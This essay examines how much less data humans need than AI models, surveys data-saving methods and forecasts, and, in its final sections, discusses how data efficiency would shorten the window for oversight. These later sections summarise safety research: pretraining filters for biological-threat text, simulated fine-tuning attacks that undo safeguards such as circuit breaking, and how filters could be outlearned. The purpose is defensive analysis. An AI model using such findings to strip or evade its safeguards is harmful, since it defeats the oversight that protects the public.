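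There is much less evidence that models save data by learning through interaction. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that they should, because people look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while pretraining text isn't chosen based on what a model already knows. Yu and Xiong's rewriter similarly targets what the model has yet to learn. They found that its text stayed useful throughout training, while text from methods that did not adapt became less useful. But the rewriter and the model never converse, so this is only indirect evidence that interaction saves data.

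### Practising in imagination

Reinforcement learning usually takes a lot of play because the agent has to try each action in the game to find out what happens. An agent with a world model can do much of this trial and error outside the game. It first plays a little and records its observations, actions and rewards. It then uses these records to train a network, the world model, to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and a chosen action. The network can produce long imaginary games when its predictions are fed back in as inputs. The agent practises in these games, learns which actions lead to high rewards, and returns to the real game to collect more experience.

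The LessWrong essay describes two such systems. Before each move, EfficientZero V2, from 2024, uses its world model to predict where several possible actions lead, and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. It also revisits old games with its latest model to learn more from them. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. Agent57 beat the human score on every game, but needed thousands of times as much play.

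The average hides some severe failures.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

The program does well when rewards come often and quick reactions matter. In games like Private Eye, a player must explore for a long time before getting any reward. A world model can't help much there, because it can only predict from what the agent has already seen. People have the advantage of knowing what is worth investigating.

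Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned a world model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that model without playing the real game. It was the first program to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in a row. Earlier methods did worse with 100 times as much data. In another test, Dreamer 4 had the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, and still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. But a new player would probably need far less than 2,500 hours, which is about five months of waking life at 16 hours a day.

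Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as data. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still count all 40 million when comparing the program with a person. He accepts that such methods are valuable when real data are scarce and computation is plentiful.

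Another commenter suggests that people may also run huge numbers of mental simulations, mostly unconsciously and much faster than real time. If so, the human total would also be too low. Without evidence of such simulations, Byrnes's way of counting is better for comparing learners, just as counting every pass through a text is better. But for someone training a robot that can damage itself, only the real attempts matter.

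World models also haven't removed the need for real data in self-driving cars. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla does something similar, but both also rely on very large amounts of data from real driving. Language models mostly do without a separate world model. In coding and mathematics, running a program or checking an answer is often easier than predicting the result.

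### Why the savings cannot be multiplied

The table compares these savings with the data gap. The last column shows how much of a 110,000-fold gap would remain if a saving applied in full to a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is a generous assumption.

| Method | Data saved | Extra computation | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | Nearly 4 times | None | 28,000 |
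| Heavy weight decay | 2.1 times | Much larger models | 53,000 |
| Weight decay and five models | 3.75 times | Five large models, many passes | 29,000 |
| Generating related documents | Roughly 2 to 3.5 times | A first model and the generated text | 31,000 to 55,000 |
| Rewriting with rewards | 3.4 to 5.2 times | Training and running the rewriter | 21,000 to 32,000 |
| *BeyondWeb* | Up to 7.7 times, in training speed | Generating the text | 14,000 |
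| Cellular automata | 1.3 to 1.6 times | A few per cent at most | 69,000 to 85,000 |
| Growing memory | Unknown | Almost none | – |
| Dreamer 4 | 100 times, against earlier methods | A world model and imagined play | – |

Most of these methods use more computation to reduce the amount of data needed. According to the LessWrong essay, this will probably become more common as researchers run out of easy improvements like the cellular automata.

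Multiplying the data savings together would make the gap seem almost closed. The product is about 600 for four passes over the data, the extrapolated 5.17 for ensembles, the highest figures for the two ways of generating text from a fixed collection, and the cellular automata. Including Dreamer 4 raises it to 60,000, which would leave a gap of a factor of about two.

One problem is that the methods overlap with current practice and with each other. According to Yang and colleagues, developers already show models their best documents as many as 30 times, so they already get some of the saving from repetition. Ensembles and rewriting both extract information that repetition misses, so using one leaves less for the other to extract.

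Researchers also measure the savings in different ways. In Yang and colleagues' larger experiment, generated documents provided 48 per cent of the possible improvement in question answering but only 17 per cent of the possible improvement in perplexity on web text. Because one method can give such different results on two tests of the same model, a factor measured by loss can't be combined with one measured by test scores. Dreamer 4's factor of 100 applies to Minecraft and can't be used to estimate how many words a model needs to learn grammar.

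Researchers can find the combined effect of several methods only by testing them together, as Kim and colleagues did with larger models and ensembles. Starting from a single model with 300 million parameters, they estimated that unlimited model size would lower the loss by 0.14 and an unlimited number of models would lower it by 0.30. Doing both would lower it by 0.40, less than the sum of 0.44. The shortfall would probably be larger for methods that are more alike, such as two ways of rewriting the same documents.

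## What closing the gap would do to forecasts

AI progressed quickly in 2026, although no public evidence suggests that the data gap narrowed much. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was found with AI. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

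AI also got much better at software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

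Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

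A large data gap has therefore not prevented rapid progress, and forecasts that assumed it would were wrong. But mathematics and programming are favourable cases, because a computer can check many of the answers and a model can generate its own practice. Robotics is harder. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI to do complex, open-ended tasks. Closing the gap would probably change forecasts more for robotics than for mathematics.

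### Automating work without closing the gap

Patel thinks AI can automate common office work without learning as efficiently as people do. He reasons that much office work consists of common tasks that companies can train models to do, and that they can afford inefficient training because they pay for it once and then use the model in billions of sessions. But he doubts that training in advance will be enough for jobs where problems unlike anything in the training data come up every day. He includes software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

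The LessWrong essay that replies to Byrnes contains a similar argument about cost. Even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, its author argues, they could still automate jobs rapidly, because a second copy of a trained model costs only the computation to run it. The condition for automation to pay can be written as:

F < n × T × (w − c)

F is the cost of collecting the data and training the model, and n is the number of people who do the job. T is the number of years before the job changes so much that the model needs retraining. A worker's yearly wage is w, and c is the yearly cost of running the AI in that worker's place.

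Suppose that F is $100 million, w is $60,000 and c is $10,000. Automation then pays for itself after 2,000 worker-years, which takes about a week if 100,000 people do the job. If only 50 people do it and the job changes every ten years, the model replaces 500 worker-years before the job changes, so it never pays for itself. A learner that needed a thousandth of the data might bring F down to $100,000, and automating the small job would then pay for itself after two worker-years. On these invented figures, closing the gap matters most for rare and fast-changing work.

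The doubtful part of Patel's argument is the line between common and unusual work, which he accepts is a question about jobs and not about AI. How quickly and easily someone can check the result may predict automation better than how common the task is. In 2026, models solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so the solutions can't have been in the training data. This work was unusual, but a model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a proof checker will reject the failures. An employee handling an unfamiliar customer complaint gets one attempt, and may not find out for months whether it worked.

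### Whether people will find a better way to learn

Yarrow Bouchard and Steven Byrnes both think that current methods lack something fundamental, but they draw very different forecasts from it.

Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems the way a person does, and equally well. Bouchard argues that AGI requires solving six research problems: data efficiency, generalisation, reliability, hierarchical planning, continual learning and learning from video. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, and that nobody can predict when basic research will succeed. Bouchard therefore concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that beyond then it is impossible to say whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

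The claim of no progress is too strong. Networks can now learn to track objects and judge depth from one child's video, and several training methods reduce the text a language model needs by a factor of two or more, though these steps are small compared with the whole gap. Bouchard also dismisses the idea that AI might solve the remaining problems itself, because people would first have to invent an AI system that can invent things. People have now built such a system for mathematics. If research is as unpredictable as Bouchard says, that is a reason to be uncertain about the next ten years as well as the decades after them.

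Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human brain's learning method can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome. Yet the brain learns efficiently, and the same design produced farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a much better algorithm that no one has discovered yet. He also thinks that roughly "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics card in a home computer, could do what the brain does. If so, one card could even train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.

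He therefore expects abrupt progress. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He suggests, without much confidence, that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

The graphics card estimate is the least secure part of Byrnes's argument. He says it comes from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he defends it outside this essay. The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but not how much computation a chip would need to imitate it or when anyone will work out how to do it.

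Byrnes explained in 2025 why nobody had found the algorithm yet by comparing it with the Riemann hypothesis, which might have an elegant proof that was simply hard to find. The proof of November 2026 supports him on this point, since it shows that a problem can defeat experts for generations and then be solved. But he also expected language models to be no more than a useful tool for finding the new algorithm, like a search engine. That is harder to believe now that AI is producing original mathematics.

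The LessWrong essay rejects both forecasts. If unfair comparisons explain most of the gap, and known methods can close most of the rest by using more computation, AGI could be near, but training it will probably take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best gaming card can provide.

This argument depends on a survey of existing methods, so it can't rule out an undiscovered one that needs less computation. One existing method, pretraining on cellular automata, already saved both data and computation. Because the known methods' savings overlap, they can't simply be added up, and nobody has shown that together they would close the gap. A commenter on the essay takes a position between the others, arguing that the missing prototype could appear at any time and that companies could then scale it up within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable problems during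 2025.

The size of the gap can't settle this disagreement. It shows how much less data a learner could need, but not when researchers might discover such a learner or how much computation it would need.

### Whether AI could find it

AI companies have a plan that does not depend on people making the discovery. They hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed argument that this would work. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its argument has five premises:

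1. AI will match human researchers at AI research while it still learns less efficiently than they do.
2. It will then improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre. This does not require ever more data, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment.
3. One of the improvements will be a method that learns about as efficiently as a person, or better.
4. That method will also work on real jobs, although AI developed it on digital tasks.
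5. Companies will provide the data about those jobs.

Forethought concludes that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the rapid improvement in software.

If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce 333 years of experience of that job. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours, or eight 40-year careers. A learner as efficient as a person would need only a fraction of this data to learn the job.

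With today's methods, the recordings might not be nearly enough. Waymo's 8 million hours on public roads are twelve times as much data, and they cover only driving. The example therefore shows what an efficient learner would make possible, not that anyone could automate a job this way now. Even an efficient learner would miss whatever the recordings leave out. Four months may not include work that happens once a year, such as closing the annual accounts, and the recordings show what workers did but not what would have happened if they had done something else. Forethought accepts that roles held by one person would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

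The argument depends most on the premise about the efficient learner, which also has the least evidence. Forethought points out that such learning is possible, since people do it, and describes four routes to it: better training from scratch, better in-context learning, training data that AI generates itself, and a search for new approaches. But it is unsure whether models trained from scratch will ever learn as efficiently as people, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. It expects that the in-context learning route would require models to work with a list of internal "thoughts" instead of words.

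The claim that the method would carry over to real jobs has better support. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Engineers designed the transformer for text and later found that it also handled images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah but also works for physics. These examples are all successes, however, and a fair test would include methods that failed to carry over. EfficientZero V2 used one method on 26 Atari games and failed badly on several.

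A lack of data could also keep the process from starting. Forethought considers this plausible, because there is plenty of computer code to learn from but far less material that demonstrates good judgement about which experiments to run. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still have limited transfer, so companies might have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Computation is another obstacle, because some improvements work only in larger training runs, and if computation stayed fixed, progress might be half as fast. Forethought says this could well prevent acceleration altogether.

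### The paradigm tax

Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax", a slowdown that AI would face because it learns inefficiently. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and programs that use the idea in different ways, rather than from the paper that introduced them. When AI invents a new technique, no such material exists, and a handful of papers written by AI won't replace it. AI might therefore match people at using the techniques it inherited but fall behind them at using its own inventions. It could write a large set of examples itself or improve how it learns, but both would slow it down.

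The tax would not necessarily stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the tax makes each take 50 per cent longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. The halving continues only if the tax lengthens every advance by the same proportion. If it instead multiplied the original durations by 1.5, 3 and 6, every advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

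Forethought expects the proportion to stay roughly constant because every new technique arrives without a body of human writing about it. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it. A technique might need far more new examples if it resembled nothing people had written about than if it closely resembled the transformer. The tax would disappear once AI could learn a technique from a few papers, as a good researcher can.

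Data quality is a related problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build training tasks from software people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this also to slow progress but not stop it, and would be surprised if such data problems more than doubled the time the whole process takes.

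### Running out of text

If the gap stays open, the supply of text becomes a limit. Bouchard wrote in 2025 that the training data for language models was nearly exhausted. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, the best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of the computation. If computation grows fourfold every year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cited, the best amount of text doubles every year. After five years a developer would want about 32 times as much text, while the web, growing at 3 per cent a year, would be only 16 per cent larger. Published training sets have grown even faster than this yearly doubling, by about 2.4 times a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 4 Scout in 2025.

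If demand for text doubles every year, a method that halves the text a model needs would delay the shortage by one year. Training on the same text four times would delay it by nearly two years, and the 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated for weight decay and ensembles would delay it by a little over two. Closing a 110,000-fold gap would delay it by about 17 years. Most methods known today would therefore delay a shortage only briefly, while human-level efficiency would delay it beyond the end of any forecast of ordinary length.

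Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much past progress has depended on data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

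Only the factor of 3.7 could reflect a better learner. A model also needs less text when the text is cleaner, but that improvement is in the text. If developers had used the whole factor of 3.7 to train on less data, closing a 110,000-fold gap at the same rate would take about 53 years. This is a poor forecast, because few researchers were trying to save data in those years, and Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. Better data may also matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained. But the result shows that the rapid progress of those years is weak evidence that models were learning more from each example.

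Patel and Han say that if good text runs out and AI-generated text can't replace it, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that. AI as a whole could still progress if pretraining stalled. Forethought thinks that a shortage of high-quality text already held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

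### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026 two companies published figures showing how their models' loss had changed over the years. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the figures for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. He thinks better prediction is the main source of progress in AI, and wants companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. He also wrote that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

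OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and the Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

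If AI were already speeding up research on pretraining, we would expect a bend like this, but there are other explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computation it had not been able to use before. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research, which fits both the explanation and the date. If gw is right, the fast fall is partly one company catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it far into the future.

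Measurement may also explain part of the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, but he points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the same text contains fewer of them, and the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. The change came too early to have caused the fast fall itself, but if uncorrected, it would make progress before 2026 look too slow and so exaggerate the ratio.

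Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offer a partial check on gw's explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared. gw's explanation predicts this pattern, since a company that never stalled has less catching up to do. If Anthropic's acceleration is real, though, it needs a separate explanation.

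Techkoll reports that two broader measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, did not change direction when OpenAI's loss did. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, and that this skill can improve while loss hardly moves. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

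Reinforcement learning may also account for earlier jumps in ability. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, pointed out in November 2026 that progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's jump to AI helping with research, but the *Shortform* suggests that it was simply the move to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later than at OpenAI. A single jump of this kind would not mean that progress will keep accelerating.

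### Why a lower loss doesn't mean less data

None of these records shows that models learned from less data. Under the scaling law, a company can lower the loss with a larger model, more data, or a method that learns more from the same data, which lowers B. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, a 20 per cent fall in the data term, B/D^β, could come from using 1.8 times as much data with the same method, or from using the same amount of data with a method that makes B 20 per cent smaller. A chart of loss against release date would look the same in both cases.

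Test scores also depend on the training text. OpenAI tests its models on code, so a model trained on more code would probably score better even if it learned no more from each line. To show an improvement in sample efficiency, a company would have to train models of the same size with an old and a new method, on increasing amounts of the same text, and report how much text each method needed to reach the same loss.

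Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years, but an algorithm that saves computation need not save data. He says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally estimated, though he still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so even 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 40 trillion tokens, as many as in the largest published training set. Forethought adds that much of what people measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, as Patel and Han found in their small models.

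In *More open questions*, Patel asks whether models now learn more from each example or whether companies have only improved the examples. The answer would be of little use in predicting progress in mathematics or programming, where models can produce their own practice examples, but it matters more for robotics and other fields where every example has to come from the real world.

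## What closing the gap would do to the time available for oversight

A company that wants its model to learn a new skill usually has to gather a lot of data first, which slows it down and gives others a chance to notice. If models needed less data, there would probably be less time for oversight, although some kinds of checking would get easier. Researchers have measured only parts of this, and the rest is argument about a kind of model that doesn't exist yet.

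| If models needed far less data | Oversight window | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies could add skills without large data collections | Shorter | Argued |
| Removing dangerous text would protect less | Shorter | Filtering measured, but not with a more efficient learner |
| Systems could keep learning after release | Shorter | Argued, with some measurements of how further training weakens safeguards |
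| More groups could build strong models | Shorter | Argued |
| Developers could correct faults with fewer examples | Longer | Argued |
| People could read the training data in full | Longer | Calculated |

### How data needs slow development and make it visible

Forethought gives examples of how companies now obtain data about skilled work. In Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowdsourcing data towards recruiting qualified experts, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software into training tasks. Projects like these involve many outsiders, so news of them spreads. A regulator who hears that a company is hiring bankers can guess what its models will be able to do next. Waymo's data collection was also easy to observe, because its cars covered their 200 million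 miles on public roads.

If a system could learn a job from 2,000 hours of recordings, about one working year, ten employees could record enough in five weeks, without advertisements or contractors. Forethought bases its prediction of rapid automation on similar arithmetic, which also implies that outsiders would get less warning.

Data collection is already an unreliable warning, though. It gives little warning in mathematics and programming, where models can generate much of their own practice. Companies also keep some models unreleased for months. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a chart that Anthropic published in December included unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Nobody has measured how much warning outsiders have had from seeing companies collect data.

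### Removing dangerous text from the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing text about it from the pretraining data. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can train the model further. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to train it on that subject from scratch, which takes time and data.

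O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

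The filtered models did no worse than unfiltered ones on general knowledge. On harmless questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons, they scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtering still held up, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

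Those 300 million tokens are about 230 million words, more than twice what a child hears by age 13. A biology student learns the same kind of material from far less text, so the protection seems to depend partly on the model needing so much text to learn.

The protection from filtering also disappeared when the prompt included a paper summary that contained the answer. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model on the subject and supplied the summary.

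A more efficient learner could also learn from documents that the filter missed. Suppose the original text contains M dangerous documents, the filter misses a fraction m of them, and the learner needs K documents to pick up the skill. Filtering works only while:

m × M < K

A filter that misses one in a thousand dangerous documents leaves 1,000 out of a million. That is harmless if the learner needs 100,000 documents, but not if it needs 100. If the number needed, K, falls by a factor of 1,000, the filter has to let through one-thousandth as many documents to give the same protection.

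In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed, or from a few examples found with a search tool. They note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English training documents that contained occasional scraps of it. But they think filtering would still help, because a model that had to work out a dangerous subject in writing would give monitoring software more to detect. That benefit depends on the model writing its reasoning down.

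Their experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing individual medical tokens with removing whole documents. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to using about a 30th of the computation. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, even though larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss. But mistakes in the labels weakened the filter considerably, and the best classifier still mislabelled about 11 per cent of tokens.

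*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a follow-up from November 2026, is less encouraging about filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi also removed medical documents, then measured how much medical text the filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They compared filtering alone with filtering plus suppression, which adjusts the parameters once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

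| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million |

After filtering alone, the largest model needed about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Suppression raised this twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data.

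These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions, while a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the attacker's fastest training settings, and their largest model was about a seventh the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison therefore shows how much filtering's apparent protection depends on the test, not that filtering has stopped working.

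Other methods may work better when filters miss documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes ways to steer what a model learns from flagged text into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer later removes. Some of what the model learns from similar, unflagged text ends up in the same parameters, so this can work even when the developer finds only half of the harmful samples. None of these studies compared learning methods that differ in sample efficiency, so nobody has measured how much less protection filtering would give if the data gap closed.

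### Systems that keep learning, and more developers

Developers now usually test a model and then release it with its parameters fixed. A system that learned efficiently from its daily work might pick up new skills within weeks of release, and the test results would then apply only to an earlier version. If thousands of customers each had their own copy, the copies would also become less alike, so testing one would reveal less about the rest. A system that developers had kept from learning a dangerous subject could learn it from a user who supplied a few papers.

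The closest measurements come from ordinary models that researchers trained further on harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before. Filtering worked less well in image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model pretrained only on images classed as safe produced unsafe pictures 16.6 per cent of the time, and 25.3 per cent after further training on safe images alone. The rate may have risen simply because the further training made the model better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind.

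So even harmless experience can change a model's behaviour in ways that an earlier test would miss. A developer could respond by repeating the tests on a schedule, or by collecting what the copies have learned and checking it before any of them keeps it. Either response would reduce some of the speed that makes such a system attractive.

A smaller need for data would also let more groups build strong models. The text a child hears by 13 would fit on a memory stick, so a group with the learning method would not need to collect a huge corpus or pay hundreds of experts. Regulators can now concentrate on a few companies. Overseeing hundreds of developers would be much harder, and any one of them could release a system before the others had finished testing theirs.

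The size of this effect would depend on how much computation the efficient method needed. If it needed as much as today's training, only well-funded groups could use it. If it ran on ordinary equipment, a leak could spread the ability to build such systems almost at once.

### Correcting faults and reading the training data

An efficient learner might also be easier to correct. To fix a fault today, a developer may have to collect many examples of the right behaviour, train on them, and check that nothing else has broken. If ten good examples were enough, the developer could finish within a day of discovering the fault. But ten bad examples could probably corrupt such a system too. Existing experiments have mostly measured this risk, by testing how little training it takes to remove a safeguard.

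One result suggests that leaving material out of the training data can make a model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions but answer ordinary ones. A model that had never seen the medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The filtered model seems to have needed only to recognise unfamiliar material. That would be less useful for a subject where a model should answer some questions and decline others.

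A small training set would also be easier to inspect. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words. The table applies that rate to four amounts of text.

| Text | Words | Working years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| What a child hears by age 13, BabyLM's round figure | 100 million | About 3 |
| Training set for *Deep Ignorance*, 550 billion tokens | 413 billion | 14,000 |
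| 15 trillion tokens | 11 trillion | 375,000 |
| 40 trillion tokens | 30 trillion | 1 million |

A hundred people could read the child-sized set in under two weeks. If each earned $60,000 a year, the work would cost about $200,000, while reading 15 trillion tokens would cost more than $22 billion. Software can already check large sets. O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs in about a day and a half on 80 processors. But software makes mistakes that careful readers might catch.

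A system that learned from sight as well as words would be harder to check. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before age twelve, and one person would need 28 working years to watch that much video. Reading every word also wouldn't reveal everything a model could learn from the text because, as Rathi and Radford point out, some passages improve a skill without appearing to be about it.

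The bigger obstacle is that a company with an efficient learner would have little reason to stop at 100 million words. It would probably train the learner on trillions, because a system that learned so much from a small amount of text could learn even more from additional text. People could then read the full training set only if developers chose to keep it small or a rule required them to.

### Limits based on computation

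Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set this threshold at 10^26. Computation makes a convenient limit because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. With repeated passes included, the usual estimate is:

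operations = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the text

A method that saves data can push this number either up or down.

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens, one pass | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 400 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens, 100 passes | 9.6 × 10^26 |
| 400 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens, one pass | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 100 trillion parameters, 133 million tokens, one pass | 8 × 10^22 |

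The first run falls just below the 10^26 threshold. The second uses a tenth of the text but repeats it so often that it goes well over. Most known data-saving methods also use extra computation, so if companies adopted them, computation thresholds would still pick out the strongest models.

In the third run, the developer needs a tenth of the text and does not repeat it, so the computation also falls to a tenth. Pretraining on cellular automata is a small real example of a method that saves both text and computation. The last run has as many parameters as a brain has synapses and uses as much text as a 13-year-old has heard. It would need about 1,250 passes over that text to reach the threshold.

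Kaplan says thresholds already miss many strong models, including most of the 2026 Claude models. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of them were far below 10^26 and that some advanced the frontier. A rule that applied the threshold to each model separately would not cover them. If regulators lowered the threshold, the rule would cover more of the ordinary models, and regulators would have to lower it again whenever training became more efficient.

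How long thresholds stay useful therefore depends on who is right about the brain. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could train a human-level system, no workable threshold would catch that system. If closing the gap takes much more computation, as predicted in the LessWrong essay, thresholds would stay useful for longer.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. This would deliberately lengthen the time available for oversight. It would also cover some models that a computation threshold misses, because a limit on loss applies whether a developer reached that loss with more data, more computation or a better method. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who, for this reason, considers loss a much better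 basis for limits than computation alone.

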